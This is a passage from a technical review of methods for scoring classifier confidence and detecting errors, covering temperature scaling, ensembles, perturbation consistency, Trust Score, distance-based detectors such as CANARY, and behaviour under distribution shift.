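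With 100 classes, matrix scaling has to fit 10,100 numbers, and the developers had 5,000 images for this. It overfitted those images and did badly on new ones. Temperature scaling fits a single number, which takes a fraction of a second. It helped on every dataset except Reuters, where calibration was already good.

### Temperature scaling can reorder predictions

Some papers state that temperature scaling never changes the ranking of predictions. That is true with two classes and false with more. Here are two outputs for a five-class problem:

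| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2.4, -20, -20, -20) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.93 | 0.65 |

At T = 1, a threshold of 0.9 accepts only the output in the bottom row, but at T = 2, a threshold of 0.67 accepts only the output in the top row.

The reason is clearer if one writes the MSP in terms of the gaps dⱼ between the largest logit and each of the others:

MSP at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T))

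The output in the top row has one close rival, with a gap of 1.6, and three that hardly matter, while the output in the bottom row has four rivals, each with a gap of 4. Raising T from 1 to 2 increases the close rival's term from 0.20 to 0.45. Each term in the bottom row rises from 0.018 to 0.135, which brings their sum from 0.07 to 0.54. The bottom output therefore has the higher MSP at first, but the top output has the higher MSP at every temperature above about 1.73. At very low temperatures only the closest rival counts, so the MSP ranks predictions as the margin does. At very high temperatures it ranks them by the average gap.

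With two classes there is only one gap, so the order can't change. With three or more, the new MSP depends on all the gaps and not just on the old MSP, so the earlier proof about strictly increasing rescalings does not apply.

The mistake usually comes from confusing the order of classes within one prediction with the order of predictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) claims that temperature scaling preserves "the ranking of predictions", but explains in brackets only that the winning class stays the same. Kalita and Singh write that the method does not change the ranking of the MSP, but their own results slightly contradict this. On STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, the average AUROC is 0.950 without temperature scaling and 0.951 with it. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so some predictions must have changed places.

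Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge the effect and give a three-class example, but they argue that swaps require finely tuned logits, because two MSPs are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument understates how often swaps can happen, because a swap only requires the two MSPs to cross at some temperature between 1 and the chosen one. Still, the effect on error detection was tiny in both Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments and Kalita and Singh's.

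Researchers also disagree about whether calibration helps identify a network's errors. In Rabanser and Papernot's summary, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue that calibration can make refusals worse, while Galil and colleagues (2023), who compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, found that temperature scaling can improve them. Both groups can be right, because changing the temperature can move errors up or down the ranking, and "calibration" covers many methods that reorder predictions differently. Rabanser and Papernot also cite work in which histogram binning and vector scaling, a reduced form of matrix scaling, consistently lowered the AUROC.

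Developers fit these methods to reduce the loss or the calibration error, not to improve the ranking. A developer who wants to reject likely errors can instead choose the temperature that gives the highest AUROC on labelled data. Cattelan and Silva studied repairs of this general kind, which adjust a weak score after training. Kalita and Singh cite that study as evidence that developers can often fix the MSP's remaining weaknesses without changing the network.

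### Combining several runs

Rescaling uses one output per input. A larger change in the ranking requires new information, such as another network's output for the same input.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. It averages their probabilities and uses the largest average as its score. Suppose one network gives its top class 0.99 on one photograph and 0.90 on another. If four more networks give those classes 0.60, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.61 on the first photograph and 0.90 every time on the second, the averages are 0.74 and 0.90. The second photograph now scores higher because the first network's 0.99 depended partly on its starting weights.

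The networks' disagreement can also serve as a score. A common measure is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the networks' average probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies. If two networks both output (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is zero because their outputs, which both indicate an ambiguous input, are identical. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is also (0.5, 0.5), but the mutual information is 0.69, the maximum for two classes. This difference may help a developer judge whether more training data would be useful, but the two inputs look equally risky for the decision to answer or refuse.

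Ensembles reduced the E-AURC the most in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 comparison, but five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. Kalita and Singh tried a version that needs less computation, with five final layers on top of the same fixed network. Networks that share all their features tend to make the same mistakes, and the AUROC rose only from 0.851 with a single final layer to 0.854 with five.

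Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Developers normally use dropout, which switches off random units, only during training. This method also uses it when the trained network classifies inputs, and averages the probabilities over many runs. Guo and colleagues attribute the idea to Gal and Ghahramani, who claimed in 2016 that such runs approximate the distribution over possible models. The method requires many runs per input, each with a weaker network. When Kalita and Singh kept dropout on at a rate of 0.5 in the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 92.1% for a normal final layer.

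A system can also run one unchanged network on several altered copies of the input. The costs compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Networks to train | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, margin or entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 |
| Five final layers on one network | 1, plus four extra final layers | about 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 20 samples | 1, with dropout | 20 |
| Six altered copies and the original | 1 | 7 |

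### Is a stable answer more likely to be right?

A network's answer seems more reliable if it stays the same when someone slightly alters the photograph, such as by rotating it two degrees. Kalita and Singh tested whether this stability provides information that the MSP does not.

They altered each image in six mild ways: a rotation of 2°, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability (LS) is the share of the six changes after which the network names the same class. Confidence deviation (CD) is the average change in the MSP. The consistency score combines them:

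consistency = ½ × LS + ½ × (1 − CD)

If an image keeps its label under five of the six changes and its MSP changes by 0.05 on average, its consistency score is ½ × 0.83 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.89.

They carried out 201 evaluations in five groups, each with three random seeds. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10, a set of landscape and street scenes, and OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans. The AUROCs for errors on unaltered test images were:

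| Models | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency | LS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed convolutional networks with a new final layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Fixed vision transformers with a new final layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| A varied set of 13 models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Five final layers on one network | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

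Consistency did worse than the MSP in every group. For the fixed convolutional networks, the deficit was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency also needs seven runs per image, while the MSP needs one, and in practice it took 8 to 15 times as long. Changing the weights in the formula or the definition of CD did not eliminate the deficit.

A score would be most valuable among very confident predictions, whose MSPs differ little. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90 (about 600 images per run, with 15 errors), the AUROC was 0.508 for label stability, 0.692 for consistency and 0.773 for the margin. Label stability does poorly partly because it is coarse. Six changes allow only seven possible values, and most predictions keep their label every time, so they tie at 1.

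A network can also be stable when it is unsure or often wrong. Kalita and Singh stopped training one final layer after 50 steps. The network was right 79% of the time, but its average MSP was only 0.26. Because its probabilities were almost even for every image, the small changes barely moved them, and its consistency score of 0.945 was nearly as high as that of a fully trained network. The failure is more harmful on the retinal scans, where the networks were right on only 57% to 66% of images yet kept their labels under more than 90% of the changes.

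Differences in class frequencies between the training and test scans explain part of that result. Drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, made up 8% of the training scans and a quarter of the test scans. One network recognized only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. When Kalita and Singh corrected the logits for the test frequencies, average recognition of drusen rose from 14% to 53%, and the gap between consistency and accuracy shrank by about 40%. They deliberately produced the same pattern with CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. A network then recognized 9% of those animals but kept its labels under 82% of the changes.

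One method that uses altered copies did beat the MSP on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920, but it only matched the MSP on the 13 varied models. It averages the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies, much as an ensemble averages over networks, instead of measuring how much the outputs disagree.

### Why stability adds so little

Kalita and Singh explain the negative result with an inequality about the margin. Suppose a small change to an image shifts the logits, and let Δ be the list of shifts, one per class.

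1. For the answer to change, some other class must catch up with the winner. It starts at least one margin behind, so it must gain at least that much on the winner.
2. The gain is that class's movement minus the winner's movement.
3. For a given overall size ‖Δ‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared movements), the gain is largest when the rival rises and the winner falls by the same amount. It is then √2 × ‖Δ‖.
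4. The answer can therefore change only if the margin is at most √2 × ‖Δ‖.

For the logits (2, 1, 0), the margin is 1. The smallest change to the logits that can alter the answer lowers "cat" by 0.5 and raises "chicken" by 0.5, and has size 0.71.

Whether a change flips the answer depends on the margin and on how the logits move. The original output already contains the margin, so stability can add information only if the logits move differently for right and wrong answers that started with the same logits.

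The inequality allows the logits to move further for wrong answers than for right ones with the same margin, so the argument depends on measurement. Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin and tested whether the size of the movement distinguished wrong answers from right ones within each group. The AUROC averaged 0.515, barely above chance, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 runs. This test ignores the direction of the movement, but label stability, which reflects both size and direction, reached only 0.535 within the same groups. On ordinary images, the answers that flip are mostly those with a small margin, and a threshold on the margin finds them in a single run.

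The same inequality lets a developer certify that the small changes won't flip the network's answer for an image. The developer measures √2 × ‖Δ‖ on a set of unlabelled images, takes each image's largest value over the six changes, and finds a level that about 95% of these values stay below. Any new image with a margin above that level gets a certificate. Among new images from the same source, at most 5% will both get a certificate and flip. In the 84 runs, 23% of images got a certificate, and only 0.02% of all images got one and flipped anyway. Certified answers were right 98.9% of the time, against 82.6% for the rest. The guarantee covers flips, not errors, and certified answers were more accurate because the certificate is a threshold on the margin.

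### Noise and deliberate attacks

If the argument holds, stability should help when something has distorted the original output. Two images may then have the same logits, one because it clearly shows a cat and the other because noise happens to produce the features of a cat. A slight blur removes some of the noise and changes only the second answer.

Kalita and Singh found this effect on CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, where the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Consistency had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's, depending on the type of noise. A score based on blur alone reached 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. But consistency did worse than the margin on blurred images, and slightly worse than the MSP over all 19 kinds of corruption (0.828 against 0.835).

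An operator may not be able to use the gain, because it depends on knowing what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to predict errors from both confidence and consistency. Adding consistency raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when they trained the model on labelled images with the same noise, by 0.067 when they trained it on other types of noise, and by 0.002 when they trained it only on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

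The largest effect came from deliberate attacks. An attacker with access to the network can repeatedly adjust the pixels in whatever direction most increases the loss, while keeping every change too small to notice easily. This produces wrong answers with very high confidence. The table gives the AUROC for telling untouched images from attacked ones, by the largest allowed change to a pixel on a scale of 0 to 255:

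| Largest change | MSP | Consistency | Movement of internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would beat the MSP here, and it did in all 42 runs. The best of the three scores measures how far the small changes move the features in the network's last hidden layer. An AUROC as low as 0.023 means that attacked images nearly always have a higher MSP than untouched ones. A rule that flagged the highest MSPs would catch most of these attacks, but it would also reject the network's best answers on untouched images.

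These attackers did not know about the check. Kalita and Singh also simulated an attacker who knew about it and tried to make the wrong answer stable under the six changes. With a strong emphasis on stability and a largest change of 4, the AUROC of consistency fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still produced a wrong answer, down from 98%. They conclude that an attacker can rarely make an answer both wrong and stable. With a weaker emphasis and a largest change of 8, however, 86% of the attacks succeeded and the AUROC was 0.67, so the check detected attacked images only somewhat better than chance.

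## Does comparison with known examples or expected features reveal more?

A score can also come from comparing the input with something other than the network's output, such as labelled training examples or a list of parts that the object should have. A photograph unlike every cat in the training set might get a low score even if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99.

### The Trust Score

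Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, check whether the training examples near an input support the classifier's answer. Their Trust Score uses only the predicted class and a set of labelled examples, so it works with any classifier. A developer can measure the distances between raw inputs or between the features in one of a network's layers. The calculation has four steps:

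1. For each training example, find the smallest radius that encloses k examples of the same class (k = 10 in the experiments). In each class, drop the share α of examples with the largest radii, because they have few others of their class nearby.
2. For a new input, measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
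4. Divide the distance from step 3 by the distance from step 2.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat". The nearest cat is 2 units away, and the nearest example of any other class, a dog, is 3 units away. The Trust Score is 3/2, or 1.5. If the classifier had answered "dog", the score would be 2/3, or 0.67. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one, so a classifier that copied the label of the nearest example would give a different answer.

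Dropping outliers protects against wrong labels. A dog photograph mislabelled "cat" lies among the dogs, far from the other cats. If it were kept, any nearby dog that the classifier calls a cat would get a high score.

The ratio ignores how large the distances are. Distances of 3 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and so do 60 and 40, although in the second case the photograph is 20 times as far from the known examples and may show a lynx or an umbrella. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the score to watch for distribution shift. An operator who does this should also record the distances.

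Inputs at extreme distances are less of a problem. An input's distance to the nearest other class is at most its distance to the nearest cat plus the gap between that cat and the other class. If the gap is 20, an input 40 units from the cat can score 1.5, but one 400 units away can score at most 1.05. With a threshold of 1.2, the classifier would reject the more distant input but could still accept the closer one.

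### What the theorem promises

Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the score, which rests on an assumption about distances. Let γ be a margin between 0 and 1. They assume that whenever the distance to one class is less than 1 − γ times the distance to another, the closer class is the more probable one. With enough training data, and apart from a correction that shrinks as the data grow, two results follow:

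- If the score is below 1 − γ, the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier.
- If the score is above 1/(1 − γ), the classifier agrees with it.

With γ = 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem doesn't cover scores in between.

An answer can match the best possible classifier's and still be wrong. For the earlier blurred garment, a score above 1.25 would guarantee only that the network answers "shirt", which is wrong 40% of the time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the score as a way to detect unreasonable decisions rather than errors in general.

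The assumption that closer means more probable already contains much of the conclusion. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the developer measures distance. For example, two photographs can have similar pixels but show different animals.

The amount of data needed also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Part of the bound on the error in locating a class shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)) for n examples in D dimensions. Halving that part takes 2^(2D) times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 20. If the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, D is the dimension of that surface, so real data may need far fewer examples than the full number of dimensions suggests.

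### How the Trust Score performed

To test the Trust Score, Jiang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring predictions and measured how many were right, for every possible share of predictions kept. They also measured how many of the lowest-scoring predictions were wrong. They used five small public datasets, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression model. The Trust Score was consistently better than the classifier's own confidence. Its advantage shrank when they trained a network for handwritten digits to increasing accuracy.

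The results on larger image datasets were much weaker. Jiang and colleagues used networks with accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST digits, 95.5% on SVHN house numbers, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. They measured distances between features in the last layers, in some cases after compressing the features to 20 numbers, and skipped the step that drops outliers. On the first three datasets, the score gave little or no improvement over confidence. They call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result" and put its chart in an appendix. Changing the layer or α made little difference.

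CIFAR-100 is a hard case for a method based on neighbours because it has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and any of the 99 other classes may have an example close to the input. Jiang and colleagues claim in their abstract that the score consistently beats confidence, but in their conclusion they limit this claim to data with a low or moderate number of dimensions.

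### Distance without a ratio

An absolute distance can separate the input at 2 units from the one at 40. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of a class, relative to how widely that class spreads in each direction. Its square, for the closest class, is

D² = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ_c is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features of that class vary and how they vary together. Suppose a class has its centre at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 in the first feature and 1 in the second, and no correlation between them. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are equally far from the centre in ordinary terms, but their Mahalanobis distances are 0.5 and 5. The first point is typical of the class and the second is very unusual.

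The formula fits best when each class forms a single oval cloud. A developer can avoid that assumption by using the distance to the k-th nearest training example. Like other novelty rejectors, both distances can miss ambiguous inputs such as the blurred garment.

Researchers designed both distances to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well the distances detect errors, using ImageNet classifiers and 77 sets of altered or unusual images. On ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.42, so wrong answers tended to lie closer to the training classes than right ones. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, it reached 0.81. The nearest-neighbour distance was close to chance on both models, at 0.49 and 0.53, while the MSP had 0.85 on both. The result also depends heavily on the images.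 On ObjectNet, an independently collected set of photographs, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.80 with the same ViT-B/16.

*TRUST-LAPSE* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) combines the Mahalanobis distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. It multiplies the distance by the input's highest similarity to a sample of training examples. As printed, this formula can give a familiar input a higher mistrust score than an unfamiliar one. For example, a familiar input with distance 2 and similarity 0.9 scores 1.8, while an unfamiliar one with distance 10 and similarity 0.1 scores only 1.0. The working version presumably uses some measure of dissimilarity instead.

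TRUST-LAPSE also compares the scores of a run of inputs (25 images, or 50 clips of sound or brain recordings) with those of known examples, and raises an alarm if a statistical test finds a difference. A run of 25 odd scores is less likely to be chance than a single one, so this suits monitoring for a change in the data. The reported AUROCs, such as 0.77 for brain recordings, measure how well the scores separate shifted inputs from familiar ones. They don't show how well the scores find errors, because a classifier can be right on a shifted input and wrong on a familiar one.

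### Distance between softmax outputs

A developer can also measure how far the softmax output itself is from a typical output for the class. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) average the softmax outputs of each class's correctly classified training examples to get a centre for that class. If the centre for "cat" is (0.96, 0.03, 0.01), the output (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) is 0.37 away from it. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (-8, -9, -10) both give this output, so the distance can't recover the information that softmax discards. With two classes whose centres are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distance ranks predictions almost exactly as the MSP does.

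Sikar and colleagues set each class's threshold at the smallest distance they measured for a wrong training prediction, and they expect every prediction below it to be correct. On the MNIST test digits, only 4 of 9,838 correct predictions were beyond their class's threshold. The method therefore appears to catch nearly every error and reject almost no correct predictions.

However, the separation depends on knowing each image's true class, which is not available when the classifier is in use. The counts for each digit match the number of test images that truly show it, so Sikar and colleagues evidently measured each wrong answer's distance from the centre of its true class. A network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 gives "4" a probability of at most 0.5, so its output must be about 0.7 or more from the centre for 4, which is where all the thresholds lie. In use, only the network's answer, "9",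 is available, and a confident mistake is very close to the centre for 9. Even with the true classes, the closest wrong test answers for the digits 3, 4 and 9 were slightly inside the thresholds.

Sikar, Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, give results that fit the distance available in use. They tried a range of thresholds on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, of which the network got 926 wrong:

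| Threshold | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.9% | 876 | 1.46% |
| 0.30 | 97.2% | 338 | 0.58% |
| 0.10 | 93.9% | 133 | 0.24% |
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 87 | 0.16% |

At a threshold of 0.70, close to those from 2024, the system still accepts 95% of the errors. Lower thresholds reduce the risk, but the table covers only images the network trained on. Neither paper compares the method with a threshold on the MSP, which uses the same outputs and needs no class centres.

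### Learning to predict the true class's probability

ConfidNet (Corbière and colleagues, 2019) trains an additional part of the network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.08 for "cat" and 0.90 for "chicken", the MSP is 0.90 but the target is 0.08. When the target is above 0.5, the classifier's answer is always right. The true class is unknown in use, so the additional part estimates this probability from the input. In the clothing experiment by Scholz and colleagues, the second network learned a yes-or-no version of the same target.

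An accurate network makes few mistakes on its own training data, so any method of this kind has few low targets to learn from. Shin and Kim did not include ConfidNet in their comparison, which covers only scores that a developer can add without further training.

### Why distance often repeats the MSP

Shin and Kim began with the information that the MSP leaves out. ViT-B/16 represents each image with 768 features, and the MSP reduces them to one number. For any given image, a small change to the features alters the MSP most in one direction and has almost no effect in the 767 directions at right angles to it.

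Very different features can give the same maximum softmax probability (MSP). Suppose a network has two classes and two features, and the difference between its logits is the sum of the features. The features (3, 1) and (30, −26) then both give a difference of 4 and an MSP of 0.98, even if no training example lies near the second point.

A distance over all the features won't necessarily find errors that the MSP misses. Shin and Kim argue that training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the last layer uses. An ordinary distance then mostly reflects how clearly the image belongs to one class, which the MSP already measures.

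On ViT-B/16, measuring distance only to training images of the predicted class, instead of to all training images, raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. Combining each version with the MSP reduced the difference to about 0.2 points, so most of what the class labels added was already in the MSP. Using only the predicted class still helped on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are especially hard to classify. There it improved on the MSP for every network, while comparison with all classes made the result worse for ViT-B/16.

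### How CANARY scores an image

CANARY is Shin and Kim's attempt to keep only the part of the distance that adds something. It leaves the classifier unchanged and works as follows:

1. Collect the features of all training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these features vary the most, using principal component analysis, and remove them. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a component described by 256 numbers.
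3. For a new image, measure the distance from its leftover component to the 100th-nearest one among the training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance to a value sᵣ, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. A value of 0.02 means that only 2% of them are as unusual.
5. Convert the MSP to a value sₘ in the same way, as the share of correctly classified validation images whose MSP is no higher.
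6. Combine the two as S = w × ln sₘ + (1 − w) × ln sᵣ.

The weight w was chosen to give the highest AUROC on ordinary validation images. The chosen w was 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network with a weaker MSP.

Taking the exponential of S doesn't change the ranking and makes the numbers easier to read. Suppose sₘ is 0.40. With w = 0.95, a change in sᵣ from an ordinary 0.50 to a suspicious 0.02 lowers the combined score from 0.40 to 0.34. With w = 0.70, the same change lowers it from 0.43 to 0.16. (If the distance is larger than that of every validation image, sᵣ is zero and the formula gives minus infinity, so a practical version needs a small minimum value.)

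Shin and Kim use neighbours in step 3 because the leftover components are distributed differently in different networks. Their distribution is nearly normal in ViT-B/16 but has many more extreme values in the transformer Swin-B and the convolutional networks. Fitting a normal distribution to each class worked about as well as using neighbours when the components were nearly normal, and worse when they had more extreme values.

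Removing the 512 directions seems to matter much less than the explanation implies. Shin and Kim varied the number of removed directions from zero to 90% of the total, and the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. On Swin-B, where CANARY's average gain over the MSP was 0.0079, removing 512 directions instead of none changed the result by less than 0.001. They say that combining the score with the MSP makes the extra class information harmless. If so, a developer could get nearly the same benefit by measuring the distance within the predicted class over all the features.

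How the scores are combined has a larger effect. Shin and Kim also tried an existing rule that multiplies the MSP by a factor based on a different feature score and uses no tuned weight. With this rule, the AUROC fell by 0.056 to 0.106 on the four networks they tested.

### Twenty detectors under 385 conditions

The main comparison covers 20 scores and five ImageNet networks. For each network there are 75 conditions with artificial corruptions (15 types at five strengths), plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. With five networks this makes 385 conditions. The table gives the mean AUROC for errors over the 77 conditions for three of the networks:

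| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| fDBD (distance to the boundaries between classes) | 0.8150 | 0.8300 | 0.8106 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |

CANARY had the best E-AURC of all 20 scores in 308 of the 385 conditions. It matched or beat the MSP in 382 conditions by E-AURC and in 379 by AUROC, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The Trust Score matched or beat the MSP's E-AURC in 130 conditions, and its AUROC was up to 0.13 lower than the MSP's.

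The improvement is very small on the better networks. On ViT-B/16 it is 0.0008, which means that out of 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, CANARY puts about 8 more in the correct order than the MSP does. On EfficientNet-B4 it puts about 88 more in the correct order, and the E-AURC falls by 11%, from 0.0875 to 0.0780. An operator with a strong network might reasonably decide against using CANARY, although the extra computation is modest. For ViT-B/16, the stored examples take about 0.6 gigabytes, and scoring an image takes about 50 microseconds on an ordinary graphics card.

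CANARY almost never does worse than the MSP, also partly because the MSP carries 95% of the weight and the combined score can't depart very far from it for most inputs. This makes the method safe to add, but the large number of small wins is weak evidence of how much it helps.

The count also gives most of the influence to artificial damage, which accounts for 375 of the 385 conditions. On ImageNet-R the picture is different:

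| Network | MSP, ordinary images | Mean gain of CANARY, 77 conditions | MSP, ImageNet-R | CANARY, ImageNet-R | fDBD, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.0008 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.0012 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.0045 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.0079 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.853 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.0088 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.851 |

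Shin and Kim emphasize that CANARY gains most on natural shifts, and it beats the MSP on ImageNet-R for all five networks. But fDBD, which is much worse than the MSP on average, beats CANARY on that dataset for all five. fDBD also had a higher mean AUROC than CANARY on corrupted CIFAR-100 images for both networks tested. A developer who expects a particular kind of shift may therefore do better with a less dependable score, if they have labelled examples of that shift to confirm this.

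In the middle columns of the table, CANARY also adds more under shift when the MSP ranks predictions worse on ordinary images, a pattern Shin and Kim call the headroom law. To rule out differences in architecture, they compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with different final training. The one with an MSP AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.0008, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.0042. They conclude that the quality of the MSP drives the gain, but the final training changes the features as well as the MSP, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. The pattern is still a useful guide, because a developer can measure how well the MSP ranks predictions on ordinary labelled images before deciding whether to add anything.

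### Errors that look typical of the wrong class

Shin and Kim state that CANARY can't detect a confident error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. Suppose a classifier that knows only cats, chickens and dogs labels a lynx "cat" with an MSP of 0.99. If the lynx's fur or background puts unusual values in the leftover component, the distance will be large and CANARY can lower the score. If all the features fall within the normal range for cats, the distance will be small, and both parts of the formula will indicate that the wrong label is trustworthy.

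More training examples of cats would not help, because the lynx already matches the existing ones. The system would need features that separate lynxes from cats, or information from outside the network. Shin and Kim propose adding distances to class boundaries or checks on the raw image as future work.

### Checking for a face, a palm and legs

One outside source of information is a person's knowledge of what an object consists of. Ghobrial and colleagues use it for detecting people in images. The main network draws a box around each supposed person, and separate detectors search the image for faces, palms and legs. The trustworthiness score of a box is

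TS = Σ β_z × a_z × R_z

summed over the detected features z. R_z is the overlap between the feature and the box, a_z is 1 if the overlap is at least 70% and 0 otherwise, and β_z is a weight, which Ghobrial and colleagues set to 1 for every feature. They describe R_z as an area but compare it with a percentage, so it is presumably the share of the feature that lies inside the box. If a face is entirely inside, a palm is 80% inside and a pair of legs is 50% inside, the score is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. (With areas in pixels, the score would favour people close to the camera.) The system accepts the detection if the score is above a threshold.

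An operator can see why a detection scored 1.8 instead of 3, which isn't possible with a distance over 768 features. But someone has to list suitable parts for every class. When the parts aren't obvious, as with handwritten digits, Ghobrial and colleagues suggest examining which pixels influence a trained network. The same kind of analysis can supply the region to check when a classifier returns a label without a box.

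Tests of the score used YOLOv5, a common object detector, on the 902-image INRIA Person set and the much larger COCO collection. Precision, the share of accepted detections that are correct, rose by about 40% when the main detector's confidence threshold was low and not at all when it was high. The average gain over all thresholds was about 20%.

That average overstates the method's benefit. At each confidence threshold, Ghobrial and colleagues chose the TS threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of real people that the system finds). They don't describe a separate set of images for this tuning. The baseline has no second filter, so it accepts many poor detections at a low confidence threshold, and an operator could remove some of them by raising that threshold. A fairer test would tune both methods on one set of images and compare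 their precision on another at the same recall. The method showed no gain at high confidence thresholds, which suggests that the difference would be well below 20%.

The improvement in F1 score also depends heavily on detecting legs. With faces alone, the score was lower than with the confidence threshold alone. Adding palms helped slightly, but the score rose above this baseline only when legs were added. Ghobrial and colleagues had to train the legs detector themselves, using a small YOLOv5 network and the lower halves of the boxes labelled "person" in COCO. This detector has the same type of architecture as the main one and was trained on the same collection, so the two may well make similar mistakes, which would make the legs detector a less independent check.

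The system refuses a correct detection when the feature detectors miss real features, for example when a person stands behind a parked car, facing away from the camera. A wrong detection can pass when the detectors report features that aren't there. A mannequin or a figure on a poster passes even when every detector works as intended, because it has a face, palms and legs.

Suppose the main network makes 1,000 detections of people, of which 800 are right. If the check passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the system accepts 720 right detections and 40 wrong ones, and precision rises from 80% to 95%. In fog, the feature detectors might find enough parts on only 30% of the real people. With the other numbers unchanged, the system accepts 240 right detections and 40 wrong ones. Precision is 86%, still above the original 80%, but the check has rejected 560 correct detections.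 In a car, treating those rejections as "nobody there" would be far more dangerous than accepting some false detections.

Ghobrial and colleagues use a separate suspiciousness score for images in which the main network may have missed someone. The score is the sum of the areas of all boxes that fell below the confidence threshold, on the theory that many large, doubtful boxes indicate a missed person. The average gain in precision was about 5%. They acknowledge that the feature detectors are also networks and can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and they recommend adding a measure of how much the input differs from the training data.

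## Do the scores still find errors when the data change?

A classifier can get worse in three separate ways when its inputs change. It can make more errors, its stated confidence can stop matching its accuracy, and its score can become worse at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Refusing to answer when the score is low still helps only if the score keeps some of this ranking ability. Even then, the answers the system does give become less reliable as accuracy falls.

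### More errors or a worse ranking

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar inputs, and its threshold accepts 90% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. The table compares this with two possible outcomes of a shift, for 1,000 inputs each:

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data, accuracy 90% | 810 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 3.6% |
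| Accuracy 50%, ranking as good as before | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 25% |
| Accuracy 50%, ranking no better than chance | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 50% |

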